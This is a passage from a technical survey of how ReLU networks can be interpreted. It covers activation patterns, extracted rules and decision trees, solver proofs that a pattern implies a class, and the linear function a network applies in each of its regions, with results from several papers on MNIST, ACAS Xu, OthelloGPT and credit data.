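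Network A is a counterexample. Its positive inputs have the patterns 10 and 01, so the generators for "positive" are (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) and x₁x₂. The input (0.6, 0.4) also has the pattern 10, so both generators are zero on it, but the network classifies it as negative. The theorem holds for network B, whose two classes have no patterns in common. Adding the on/off state of A's output to the pattern would also separate its classes, but only because the pattern would then include the classification.

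In practice the sets come from training examples, which causes the opposite error. If no training example of a new input's class produced the same pattern, at least one generator is nonzero and the test rejects the input, even if only one unimportant neuron differs. Almost every image had its own pattern in the first layer of Mouton and Davel's wide networks, so most new images would probably fail that layer's test for all ten digits. A tree can still classify such an image because each path doesn't test most of the neurons.

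According to a second theorem, every large enough sample of the training examples gives the same ideal. This is stronger than the ideal eventually settling as examples are added one by one, which must happen because only finitely many patterns exist. If one of 1,000 training examples has a pattern that no other example shares, the other 999 give a different ideal, so "large enough" means all 1,000. Even the final ideal describes only the training examples, and new inputs of the class can have further patterns.

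The paper's MNIST network has hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, which allow 2⁸⁰ (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) activation patterns. The researchers report average images and output weights for this network instead of polynomials. For each hidden neuron, they subtract the average of the images that leave it off from the average of the images that switch it on. They then examine the weights from the hidden neurons to the ten outputs. Neuron 3 strongly supports the digit 3, and neuron 8 counts against it. Neurons 6 and 8 support the digit 0, while neurons 4 and 5 count against it. No digit relies on a single neuron. This analysis describes the network reasonably well, but it would be the same without the ideals.

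### Codes in the weights

Researchers can also find logical rules by examining the weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas. One formula had 16 true-or-false inputs in eight pairs and was true if both inputs in at least one pair were true. The network had 16 hidden neurons.

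A neuron can compute "x₃ and x₁₁" as ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1), which is above zero only when both inputs are 1. The trained network did something similar on several neurons at once. Both x₃ and x₁₁ had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, which had negative biases. Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons a code. The pair x₉ and x₁₃ had the code 0, 6, 8 and 14.

To recover the formula, they paired each input with the input whose weights, ignoring signs, correlated most closely with its own. This almost always gave the right pairs when the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

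Because codes overlap, the state of a single neuron can be ambiguous. Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs, and it can also switch on when x₃ and x₄ are true, although they come from different pairs. A rule about one neuron would miss information in the whole code, where x₃ and x₄ share only neurons 0 and 4, but x₃ and x₁₁ share six neurons.

A layer can hold only a limited number of codes. Adler and colleagues estimated this limit for formulas made of k clauses, each requiring four inputs to be true. With j hidden neurons and m inputs, the first layer has j × m weights. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their incoming weights are positive, so about jm/4 weights are available for codes. Each clause uses four of these weights for every neuron in its code, so the average code can include about jm/(16k) neurons. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses,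 that is two neurons per code. The networks started to make errors at about this point, and they appeared to have no other method.

The researchers also tested the codes on networks trained to detect whether a string of 128 bits contained four 1s in a row. For each starting position, the code consisted of the neurons with a positive output weight and positive weights from the four bits starting there. The average code had about 13 neurons. A decoder detected a run of four 1s wherever the output of every neuron in the code reached a cutoff calculated from that neuron's weights and bias, so it used magnitudes as well as on/off states. The table shows average error rates for 50 trained networks, each tested on 2,000 strings.

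| | False alarms | Missed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.71% | 1.65% |
| Decoder | 6.82% | 7.66% |

The test strings were about half positive and half negative, so the network was right about 98.8% of the time and the decoder about 92.8%. The decoder made about six times as many errors, perhaps partly because it ignored the neurons with negative output weights, which provide evidence against a run. On 82.6% of strings, the decoder gave exactly the right list of starting positions, even though the network had only learned to give a yes-or-no answer. The codes evidently capture much of how the network solves the task, but not enough to replace the network.

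### What makes a rule readable

Short rules are easier to read. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) notes that writing one rule for each pattern that activates a neuron turns the network into a large lookup table. It instead uses M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to hold. "At least five of these ten neurons are on" is a single M-of-N rule, but listing the alternatives separately takes 252 combinations of five neurons. M-of-N rules also resemble the way a neuron compares a sum with a threshold.

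Even rules from decision trees can be long. *Prophecy* (2025) learns such rules from on/off states and can then try to prove them. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) adapted the tool to compare neuron values with thresholds. For each MNIST digit and four groups of digits, they kept the rule that covered the most training images without an error. The rules for their first network had 23.4 conditions on average. On test images, a rule was right 99.6% of the time when it applied, but it covered only 60.3% of the images it should have. For another network, coverage was 82.3%.

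Formica and colleagues think engineers can probably interpret rules of this length, which seems optimistic for 23 conditions. Some conditions are redundant, though: the rule for the digit 1 requires a neuron to be above 4.34 and later above 5.34. That neuron appears to be the network's own score for a 1, so this part of the rule is easy to understand but explains little.

A short rule is useful only if someone knows what its neurons respond to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, a method that assigns an on/off state to each filter in an image network and learns rules from these states. One such rule classifies an image as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. The rule is readable because its conditions have names. If the filter labelled "pillow" also responds to curtains, the rule will be just as readable but will describe the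 network incorrectly.

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, tried to give meanings to neurons in a small language model that labels tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. For each emotion, they chose 15 neurons and gave each one the cutoff that best separated that emotion from the others. A neuron counts as on if its value reaches the cutoff. Each pattern of on and off neurons that occurs for the emotion becomes one clause of a long rule, which a decision tree then shortens. For example, the patterns 1111, 1110 and 1101 give three clauses, which can be shortened to "neurons 1 and 2 are on, and at least one of neurons 3 and 4 is on."

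The shortened rules for the last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the model. They had 114 clauses across the four emotions, typically with four to six conditions each. Any one clause is easy to follow, but 114 are a lot to read. The rules for the first layer had 240 clauses and were only 38.92% accurate.

To find out what the conditions meant, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets and checked whether a clause stopped applying. For sadness, the main clause in the first layer depended mostly on words such as "the" and "of", while in the last layer it depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". When used to detect sad tweets, these last-layer words had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an existing dictionary of emotional words. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The words therefore detect sad tweets better than the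 dictionary does, but a score of 0.5 suggests that they miss much of what the neurons respond to.

Trees can also describe the neurons themselves. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted each neuron with a tree of questions about the board, at most four levels deep. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in output for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

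The researchers then checked whether the descriptions matched what the neurons did. They zeroed the outputs of neurons whose rules described a particular line of pieces that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases where that line made the move legal, compared with 7.9% where a different line did. The descriptions therefore identify something the model uses, although in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without those neurons.

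A rule is only as clear as its least clear condition, so longer rules are more likely to be unclear. About 45% of the neurons in that OthelloGPT layer had a good short description. If a rule used five of the layer's neurons chosen at random, the chance that all five had good short descriptions would be about 2%.

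## Proving that a pattern implies a prediction

A rule can hold for every example in a large dataset and still fail on a new input. *Prophecy*, the rule-learning tool mentioned above, produced a rule for the MNIST digit 2 that specifies the on/off states of 15 neurons. All 917 training images that satisfied the rule were twos that the network classified correctly, but the same was true of only 94.7% of the held-out images that satisfied it. Testing more images would give a better estimate of the error rate but could not show that the rule holds for every input. For ReLU networks, a proof is sometimes possible because a pattern reduces the question to linear inequalities.

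### Full patterns

To prove that a pattern implies a class, it is enough to show that no input with the pattern gets a different class. This is easy for a full pattern because the inputs that share it satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, and the network's output for them is a single linear function plus a constant. The condition that the network gives a different class is therefore also linear. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, either finds a counterexample or shows that there is none.

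Take pattern 10 in network B, which should imply "positive". A counterexample would have to meet three conditions:

- x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 > 0, because neuron 1 is on
- x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 ≤ 0, because neuron 2 is off
- x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 ≤ 0, because the answer is "negative"

The first and third conditions contradict each other, so the rule holds for every input. In network A, the same pattern gives the conditions x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5. The input (0.6, 0.4) meets all three, so the rule is false for that network.

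Adding the condition x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 would make A's rule true. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* that adding a condition of this kind always works for a full pattern. But in A the added condition is the network's own test for "positive", so it implies the prediction without the pattern.

Linear programs normally allow only "at least" and "at most", not strict inequalities, so boundaries need some care. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero as both on and off. In network B, that would add the points where x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 to pattern 10, and B outputs "negative" at those points. One solution is to maximize how far the first condition exceeds zero while the other two hold. The maximum is 0, so there is no true counterexample.

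With ten classes, the check takes nine linear programs, one for each class that could beat the expected one.

### Partial patterns

A partial pattern covers more inputs than a full pattern, which often covers very few, but each free neuron doubles the number of full patterns that could complete it. With 40 free neurons there are 2⁴⁰ completions, or about 1.1 trillion, although many may be impossible. Network B is small enough to check by hand. The partial pattern "neuron 1 is on" has two completions: 10, which implies "positive", and 11, which cannot occur. The first branch of B's decision tree is therefore correct for every input that reaches it.

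Fixing early neurons can also determine later ones. Gopinath and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers of two neurons, where the first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the pre-activations in the next layer are 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which must be positive, and −0.5(x₁ − x₂), which must be negative. Fixing the two first-layer neurons therefore determines the whole pattern and the predicted class. More generally, the inputs that match a partial pattern form a convex region if the pattern also fixes every neuron that feeds into the ones it fixes. The output may still be nonlinear inside that region, because later neurons can turn on or off.

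For most partial patterns, the proof needs a constraint solver. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) writes each ReLU as an either-or condition, in which either the pre-activation is at most zero and the output is zero, or the pre-activation is at least zero and the output equals it. Marabou, a solver that appears in much of the work below, extends a classic linear programming algorithm to repair violations of these conditions. When the pattern fixes a neuron's state, linear conditions replace its either-or condition, which makes the problem easier.

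*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes branch and bound, another common approach. The verifier first computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. If the whole range satisfies the rule, the proof is finished, and if the verifier finds a real counterexample, the rule is false. Otherwise it splits the problem into easier cases, such as one with a certain neuron on and one with it off, and tries again on each.

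### From a decision tree to a proof

Gopinath and colleagues developed the method that later became Prophecy:

1. Run the network on a dataset, recording each input's on/off states in one layer and the network's answer.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the answer from the states.
3. Keep the paths on which every example has the same answer.
4. Rank these paths by support, the number of examples that follow them.
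5. Ask a solver for an input that follows the path but gets a different answer.
6. If there is one, add conditions to the rule and repeat step 5.

In step 6, the method first fixes any other neurons in the layer that have the same state for all the path's examples. This narrows the rule without losing any of those examples. If the proof still fails, the method fixes the whole layer to the states of a single example. If that fails too, it discards the rule.

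A second method in the 2019 paper starts from one input and its full activation pattern. It removes the constraints on whole layers, beginning with the last, until the proof fails. It then restores the constraints on the layer that caused the failure and tries to remove them one neuron at a time. The number of training inputs covered varies greatly between the resulting rules. For an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, one rule for the digit 9 fixed all 100 neurons and covered a single training image, while a rule for the digit 6 fixed the first layer and one neuron in the second and covered 3,904.

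### Collision avoidance and handwritten digits

The main test used ACAS Xu, a system of 45 networks that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Gopinath and colleagues studied one of the networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. A pattern in its fifth layer covered 109,417 of the 384,221 inputs in the dataset, and the network's advice for all of them was "clear of conflict". The solver proved a version of the rule that this pattern implies this advice within five minutes, after two refinements. The second refinement can exclude some examples, so the proved version may have covered fewer inputs. The researchers also proved 3,600 narrower rules, which took about a minute each.

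These rules can help explain the network's advice. The researchers started from one input and removed its values one at a time, as long as a solver confirmed that the rest still guaranteed the pattern. In one case, the speeds of both aircraft did not matter once the distance and the two angles were fixed. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and said it was new to them.

Patterns can also split a hard proof into two easier ones. To prove that the network predicts "clear of conflict" for every input in some range, the solver can first prove that every such input follows the layer-5 pattern, and then that the pattern implies the prediction. The table compares this approach with direct proofs for three properties.

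| Property | Direct proof | Proof using patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | about 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | about 5 hours | up to 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the first comparison is straightforward. For properties 2 and 3, the pattern covered only part of the range, so the researchers split the work into many parallel jobs. The total computing time was therefore longer than the times in the table.

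Rules can also be useful without a proof. In a more accurate MNIST network with eight hidden layers, when an image matched a rule at an early layer, the researchers returned the rule's class and skipped the remaining layers. Using rules that were at least 98% accurate on validation images cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

### The 2025 tool and a vision-language model

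*Prophecy* automates these steps, uses Marabou for the proofs, and allows rules with thresholds other than zero. Its proofs cover fewer inputs than the rules do. For every pixel and every neuron in the chosen layer, the tool finds the lowest and highest values among the training images that follow the rule, then checks only inputs within those limits. The proof doesn't apply to a new image that follows the rule but has even one pixel outside its limits.

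The tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but this rule was unusually easy. It applies to the last layer's ten values, which appear to be the network's scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other scores to be at most 1,778.3, which already rules out those eight digits. The tool only had to prove that 5 also outscores 9, whose score may be as high as 2,664. The on/off rule for the digit 2 was harder to prove. The solver ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes.

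The same paper tests the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The task was to predict whether CLIP would classify a photograph of a car or truck correctly, using 263,168 values from one of its layers. One rule predicted a correct classification. It was right for all the training images that satisfied it, but for only 67.0% of the test images that did. The published percentages imply that the test set had 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so always predicting "correct" would be right 67.1% of the time. A rule for detecting errors flagged 11 test images, four of which CLIP had misclassified. On this evidence the rules have no clear predictive value, although the paper describes them as promising. With only about 350 training images and so many values to choose from, a tree can easily find splits that fit by chance. The paper reports no proofs for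 CLIP.

### One pattern for a whole class

Most research on proving properties of networks concerns whether a network gives the same answer throughout a small "ball" around a known image, meaning every image whose pixels all differ from the original by at most some radius. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, point out that such balls are too small to contain new images. The largest radius in a 2021 competition for verification tools was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by well over that in at least one pixel. Larger balls soon contain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the network give a wrong answer. For one image of a 1, the researchers found such examples within a radius of 0.2.

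They replace the balls with one partial pattern per class, built from the training images of that class. The pattern fixes a neuron as on if at least a share δ of the images switch it on, fixes it as off if at least that share leave it off, and otherwise leaves it free. Suppose four neurons are on for 100%, 99.5%, 60% and 0.5% of the images. With δ = 1, the pattern fixes only the first neuron, as on. With δ = 0.99, it fixes the first two as on and the fourth as off.

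Lowering δ therefore allows more exceptions per neuron but makes the pattern stricter, because the pattern then fixes more neurons and an image has to match all of them. The table shows the effect on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| δ | Ones that follow the pattern for 1 | All images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 208 |
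| 0.99 | 84.5% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 40.2% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 11.1% | 7.8% | 0 |

For a network with four layers of 256 neurons, Marabou proved that every input that follows the δ = 0.99 pattern for the digit 1 gets the answer "1". The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 ones in the test set, while balls around training images cover none. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering 84% of "the data on MNIST", but that figure applies only to the digit 1. With δ = 1 the pattern covers nearly all the ones, but the rule is false. Within 0.2 of a single image, the solver found inputs that followed the pattern and got a different answer.

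The patterns should also be mutually exclusive, so that no input follows the patterns of two digits. Two patterns clearly exclude each other if one requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off, and a solver can check the remaining pairs. For every pair of digits, the researchers could construct an input that followed both patterns when δ = 1, but they proved that no such input exists when δ = 0.99.

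A proof can also be limited to inputs that both lie in a ball and follow a pattern. The researchers tried this with the δ = 0.99 pattern on seven MNIST images that had known adversarial examples. For six of them, they proved that the network's prediction stays the same for these inputs up to a radius of 0.3. The proof doesn't have to cover the adversarial examples because they don't follow the pattern, but they still fool the network, so it is no more robust than before. On CIFAR-10, using a network with 2,568 ReLUs and δ = 0.9, the proof succeeded for three of seven images at a radius of 0.12, and it ruled out only one wrong class per image.

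### Patterns with fewer neurons

Many of the neurons in these patterns are unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for minimal patterns, in which freeing any further neuron would make the proof fail. There may be several minimal patterns of different sizes. The paper compares three ways to find one:

- Coarsen frees one neuron at a time and asks the solver whether the proof still works. If it does not, the neuron goes back into the pattern. This takes about one solver call per neuron.
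- StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons at once. If the proof works, the search continues with only the neurons that are left. If s neurons are needed, each neuron stays in the pattern with probability e^(−1/s), so all s remain with probability 1/e, or about 37%.
- OptAdvPrune generates adversarial examples and keeps the neurons whose states in those examples differ from the pattern. It calls the solver only at the end.

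The table shows results for one class of a breast cancer classifier with 128 hidden neurons and for the digit 0 in an MNIST network with 1,024. Coverage is the share of the class's test examples that follow the pattern.

| Method | Cancer: neurons | Solver calls | Coverage | Digit 0: neurons | Solver calls | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.4% | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
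| Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.4% | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.3% | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.4% | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

About a quarter of the neurons are enough in the cancer network, but the MNIST network needs nearly half. Random groups are a good compromise for MNIST, reducing solver calls from 751 to 33 while losing about six points of coverage. Geng and colleagues estimate that Coarsen's pattern for the digit 0 covers a region about 10⁸ times larger than the original. In a space with 784 dimensions, a box grows by that factor if each side gets just 2.4% longer.

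The coverage figures need some caution. The paper's definition accepts a pattern even if the proof holds only inside a ball around a reference image, so an example can follow an accepted pattern and still lie outside the region the proof covers. Each solver call was also limited to five minutes, and neurons whose checks timed out stayed in the pattern, so some may be unnecessary. The appendix lists the same neuron counts for digits 2, 3 and 5 as the main text does for 0, 1 and 4, and repeats them for 7, 8 and 9, which looks like a copying error.

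VGG-19, an ImageNet network with 8,192 neurons in the layers studied, was too large for the solver, so the researchers could only estimate minimal patterns. None of the adversarial examples they generated followed the pattern of the original image's class. But the attacks were designed only to change the network's answer, and an attack designed to match the pattern as well might succeed.

### Limits of the proofs

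These checks are computationally hard, though better software can speed them up. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies the problems of deciding whether a set of rules is true of a network, whether the rules contradict each other, and whether they determine the output for every input. Most versions of these problems are co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known efficient method can always establish that none exists.

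*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers often save time by calculating bounds on the output instead of solving the problem exactly. If the bounds are valid, the verifier never proves a false rule, but it may fail to prove a true one because the bounds are too loose.

A proof about a pattern also applies to only one trained network, so after retraining one has to learn and prove the rule again. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives requirements from existing algorithms for the same task. These requirements can apply to several networks, and experts can check whether they make sense.

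Finally, proving that a pattern implies a prediction does not show that the prediction is correct. Geng and colleagues suggest that their proved pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but that definition would also include any noise that produces the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues started from an image of a 1 that their network classified as a 2, and found a box of similar inputs that it also classified as 2. A proof for that box would only confirm that the network makes the same mistake on every input in it.

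## The linear function inside each region

A proof that a pattern implies a class does not show how the individual input values affect the result. The linear function that the network applies to inputs with that pattern does. For a network with one output, this function consists of a constant and one coefficient per input. Each coefficient is the amount by which the output changes when that input rises by one unit, as long as the pattern stays the same. The two small networks from the first section have these functions:

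| Network | Pattern | Score | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 |
| A | 01 | x₂ − x₁ | −1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input (0.6, 0.4) has pattern 10 in network A, so its score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Network A outputs "positive" for scores above 0.5, so x₁ would have to rise by more than 0.3 to change the output. The linear function also distinguishes this input from (0.9, 0.1), which has the same pattern but a score of 0.8.

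The explanation holds only inside the region. If x₁ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the function for pattern 10 gives −0.3, but the input now has pattern 01 and its real score is 0.3. Both coefficients have changed sign, so raising x₁ raises the score in one region and lowers it in the other.

Network B gives the same answer as A on every input, but at (0.6, 0.4) both of its coefficients are zero. x₁ still matters there, because raising it by 0.31 changes B's answer to "positive", just as it does in A. The coefficients describe how a particular network computes its score close to an input, so two networks with identical answers can have different coefficients.

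### Listing the regions that hold data

A large network has too many regions to inspect them all, but the ones that contain training examples are easy to find. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) run the training set through a network, collect the distinct activation patterns and calculate the linear function for each. In a two-class problem, the network converts the function's output into a probability in the same way as logistic regression, so each region has its own logistic regression model. Together, these linear functions have 100% fidelity to the network on the training examples because they perform the same calculation as the network in each region.

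They tried this on four datasets: a noisy wave, two concentric circles, Boston house prices and credit applications from the company FICO. The house-price network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and the others had four layers of 40.

| Dataset | Inputs | Training examples | Regions with data | Share with one example or one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 1,600 | 64 | – |
| Circles | 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
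| House prices | 13 | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO | 35 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The FICO network has 7,423 regions, almost as many as it has training examples. Even if every region with more than one example held just two, more than 6,900 regions would have only one. Writing out a linear model with 35 coefficients for each region does little to make the network easier to understand.

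These coefficients are exact because they are calculated from the weights, not estimated. But training only pushes the network towards the right answer at the training examples, and a single example does little to determine the slope around it. The region containing it may also be so small that the coefficients stop applying after a slight change to the input. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the linear models for such regions unreliable and interpret only those for larger regions.

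How well a region's linear function works outside that region depends on the data. The measure here is AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The largest region in the circles network held 62 examples. Its model had an AUC of 0.74 on those examples and 0.50, no better than guessing, on the whole training set. This is expected because a straight line can follow a circle only for a short stretch. In a network that predicted mortgage defaults, the model for the largest region did slightly better on all loans (0.83) than on the loans in its region (0.79).

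To summarize many regions at once, Sudjianto and colleagues square each input's coefficient in every region, weight it by the number of examples in that region and add up the results. Squaring keeps positive and negative coefficients from cancelling. In network A, this measure gives x₁ and x₂ equal importance, which is reasonable, but it hides that their effects reverse between regions. A plot of the separate coefficients would show the reversal.

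### Merging regions

Many neighbouring regions have similar linear functions, so a shorter list may do nearly as well. Sudjianto and colleagues merge them as follows:

1. Find each region's center, the average of its training examples, and link the region to those with the nearest centers.
2. Repeatedly join linked groups whose coefficients and constants are most alike, until a chosen number of groups remains.
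3. Add any group with too few examples, such as fewer than 30, to the nearest large group.
4. Fit a new linear or logistic model to the training examples in each group.

The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. The score is mean squared error (lower is better) for the first and third datasets and AUC for the others.

| Dataset | Network, test score | Merged models, test score | Average number of models |
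|---|---|---|---|
| Wave (error) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
| Circles (AUC) | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| House prices (error) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| FICO (AUC) | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

Merging reduces accuracy the most on the two curved problems, where the straight pieces need to be short. On the FICO data, merging reduces thousands of regions to one or two models with no loss of accuracy. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a neural network is more complicated than this dataset requires and that logistic regression would be enough.

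That conclusion is about the data more than the network. Step 4 fits the new models to the examples, so they can correct the network's mistakes or make different ones. The paper doesn't report the merged models' fidelity, or how closely they match the network's predictions. Fidelity should matter to someone who has to explain a decision the original network made, though it may not matter to someone who wants a good credit model.

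The mortgage network had 55 inputs and two layers of five neurons. Its training loans fell into 62 regions, 14 of which had only one loan or one outcome. Merging the regions left three groups and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. In the largest group, with about 85% of the loans, credit score and loan-to-value ratio mattered most. In the second group, where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the main factor was whether they were already behind on payments. In the third, which consisted mostly of safe loans, it was whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis. This is a plausible account of the mortgage market, but the third group had 219 loans and only about 32 defaults, which is very little data for a model with 55 inputs. That model's AUC of 0.987 on its own training loans may be largely due to overfitting.

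### How patterns combine across layers

The later layers can apply the same linear function to two inputs even if their full patterns differ. For example, if the patterns agree from the fourth layer to the last, the network applies the same linear function to both inputs from the third layer's outputs onwards. *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2020) represents these patterns as a graph. Each node is a pattern that some input produces in one layer, and an arrow joins patterns that the same input produces in consecutive layers. Every input follows a path through the graph, and the network starts to handle different inputs alike where their paths meet.

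The algorithm uses the graph to group images, starting with those that have the same pattern in the last layer. If the network gives images in a group different labels, the algorithm splits the group by the pattern in the previous layer, as long as this makes the labels less mixed, and continues backwards through the layers. So a group can be much larger than the set of images in a single activation region.

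On MNIST, a network with five layers of 32 neurons had 98.3% accuracy and an average of about four images per group. Two networks with narrower layers averaged three and five. All three networks also had some very large groups, with up to 2,000 images. Misclassified images were mostly alone in their groups, while correctly classified ones tended to be in much larger groups. This is partly because an image near the boundary between two digits is more likely to share a late pattern with images that get another label, and the algorithm then splits that group further. The algorithm uses only the network's own labels, so it had no direct information about which images were misclassified.

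### Exact trees and lists of regions

The decision trees described earlier ask about neuron states, so someone has to run the network before using the tree. An exact conversion asks about the inputs instead. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, present a method called RENTT that turns each neuron's on/off boundary into a question and puts the matching linear function at the end of each branch. For network A, the tree is:

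1. Is x₁ − x₂ above 0? If so, the score is x₁ − x₂.
2. If not, is x₂ − x₁ above 0? If so, the score is x₂ − x₁, and otherwise it is 0.

Comparing the score with 0.5 gives the class. This tree has 100% fidelity on all possible inputs, which no tree on A's bits can achieve. In a deeper network, each question about a later neuron depends on the earlier answers, because they determine how the neuron's total varies with the inputs.

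RENTT also covers convolutional and recurrent networks. It can approximate smooth activation functions with straight pieces, but the tree is then inexact and may need many more branches. The main drawback is that each question in the tree can involve every input. A question that compares a weighted sum of 784 pixels with a threshold is no easier to read than the neuron it came from. With N hidden neurons, the tree could have up to 2ᴺ branches before impossible ones are removed. Monke and colleagues report that RENTT was efficient in their experiments, but they expect scaling problems for image tasks.

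Because the trees are hard to read, Monke and colleagues calculate the importance of each input from the linear functions, for one decision, part of the input space or a whole dataset. They call these values "ground truth" and find that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP give different values. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs according to how it changes when some of them are missing. Both can use points outside the region that contains the input. For network B at (0.6, 0.4), the exact coefficients are zero, but a method that tried larger changes would show that x₁ and x₂ matter. The two kinds of method therefore measure different things, and a disagreement does not prove that one is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that the comparison may favor their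 own method.

A network can also be written as a list in which each entry gives a region's inequalities and its linear function. In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) build such a list one layer at a time. For each combination of on and off states, a linear program checks whether any input satisfies all the inequalities so far. If none does, the algorithm skips every combination that builds on that one. They prove that the list computes the same function as the network, so its fidelity is also 100%.

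With 50 hidden neurons and one output, the list could in theory have 3 × 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 3.4 quadrillion. (The factor of three is there because these networks cut off outputs below 0 and above 1.) The largest number of regions in any of Preto and Finger's random networks was 1,852, in a network with five layers of ten neurons. Networks with ten layers of five neurons had at most 228. Preto and Finger attribute the difference to the width of the layers, but the wider networks also had ten inputs instead of five, and the number of inputs also strongly affects the number of regions. They report no run times, and they expect the lists to become unmanageable for real networks.

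A list of regions can sometimes be turned into a logical formula. Network A's score is max(x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁), and a similar combination of maximums and minimums exists for any list with what Preto and Finger call the lattice property. A list has this property if, for every two regions, it contains a linear function that is at or below the first region's function throughout the first region, and at or above the second region's function throughout the second. Of 1,100 random networks, 1,099 had the property. The exception had 91 regions, and splitting some of them would give it the property.

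The formulas use Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. The statement "x₁ and x₂ are equivalent" has the value 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, and negating a statement subtracts its value from 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, network A's score is therefore the truth value of "x₁ and x₂ are not equivalent". Few networks will have a formula this short, because a formula's length depends on the number of regions.

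### The graph of neighbouring regions

Merging regions requires knowing which ones are close to each other. Sudjianto and colleagues judge this by the centers of the training examples, but activation patterns can also be used, because crossing a face shared by two regions normally switches one neuron. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines a graph in which each node is a pattern and an edge joins any two patterns that differ in one neuron. However, *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) proves that a list of the patterns that occur does not determine which regions meet.

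Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, tested whether the main division of this graph matches the boundary between two classes. They gave each region a number from the Fiedler vector, which comes from a matrix describing the graph's connections. Neighbouring regions have similar numbers, and all the numbers add up to zero. They then put regions with positive numbers on one side and regions with negative numbers on the other. This tends to divide a graph where few lines connect two large parts.

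With four regions in a row, the division falls in the middle. Bosca and colleagues also tried weighting each region by one plus its number of training examples. If the first of the four regions holds nine examples and the others none, the weights are 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the division moves to just after the first region.

Small networks were trained on two concentric circles and two interleaved crescents until both classified every training and test point correctly. The table shows the share of regions on the wrong side, counting only regions that contain training data.

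| Dataset | Hidden layers | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6, 6 | 19.05% | 0% |
| Crescents | 5, 5, 5 | 10% | 0% |

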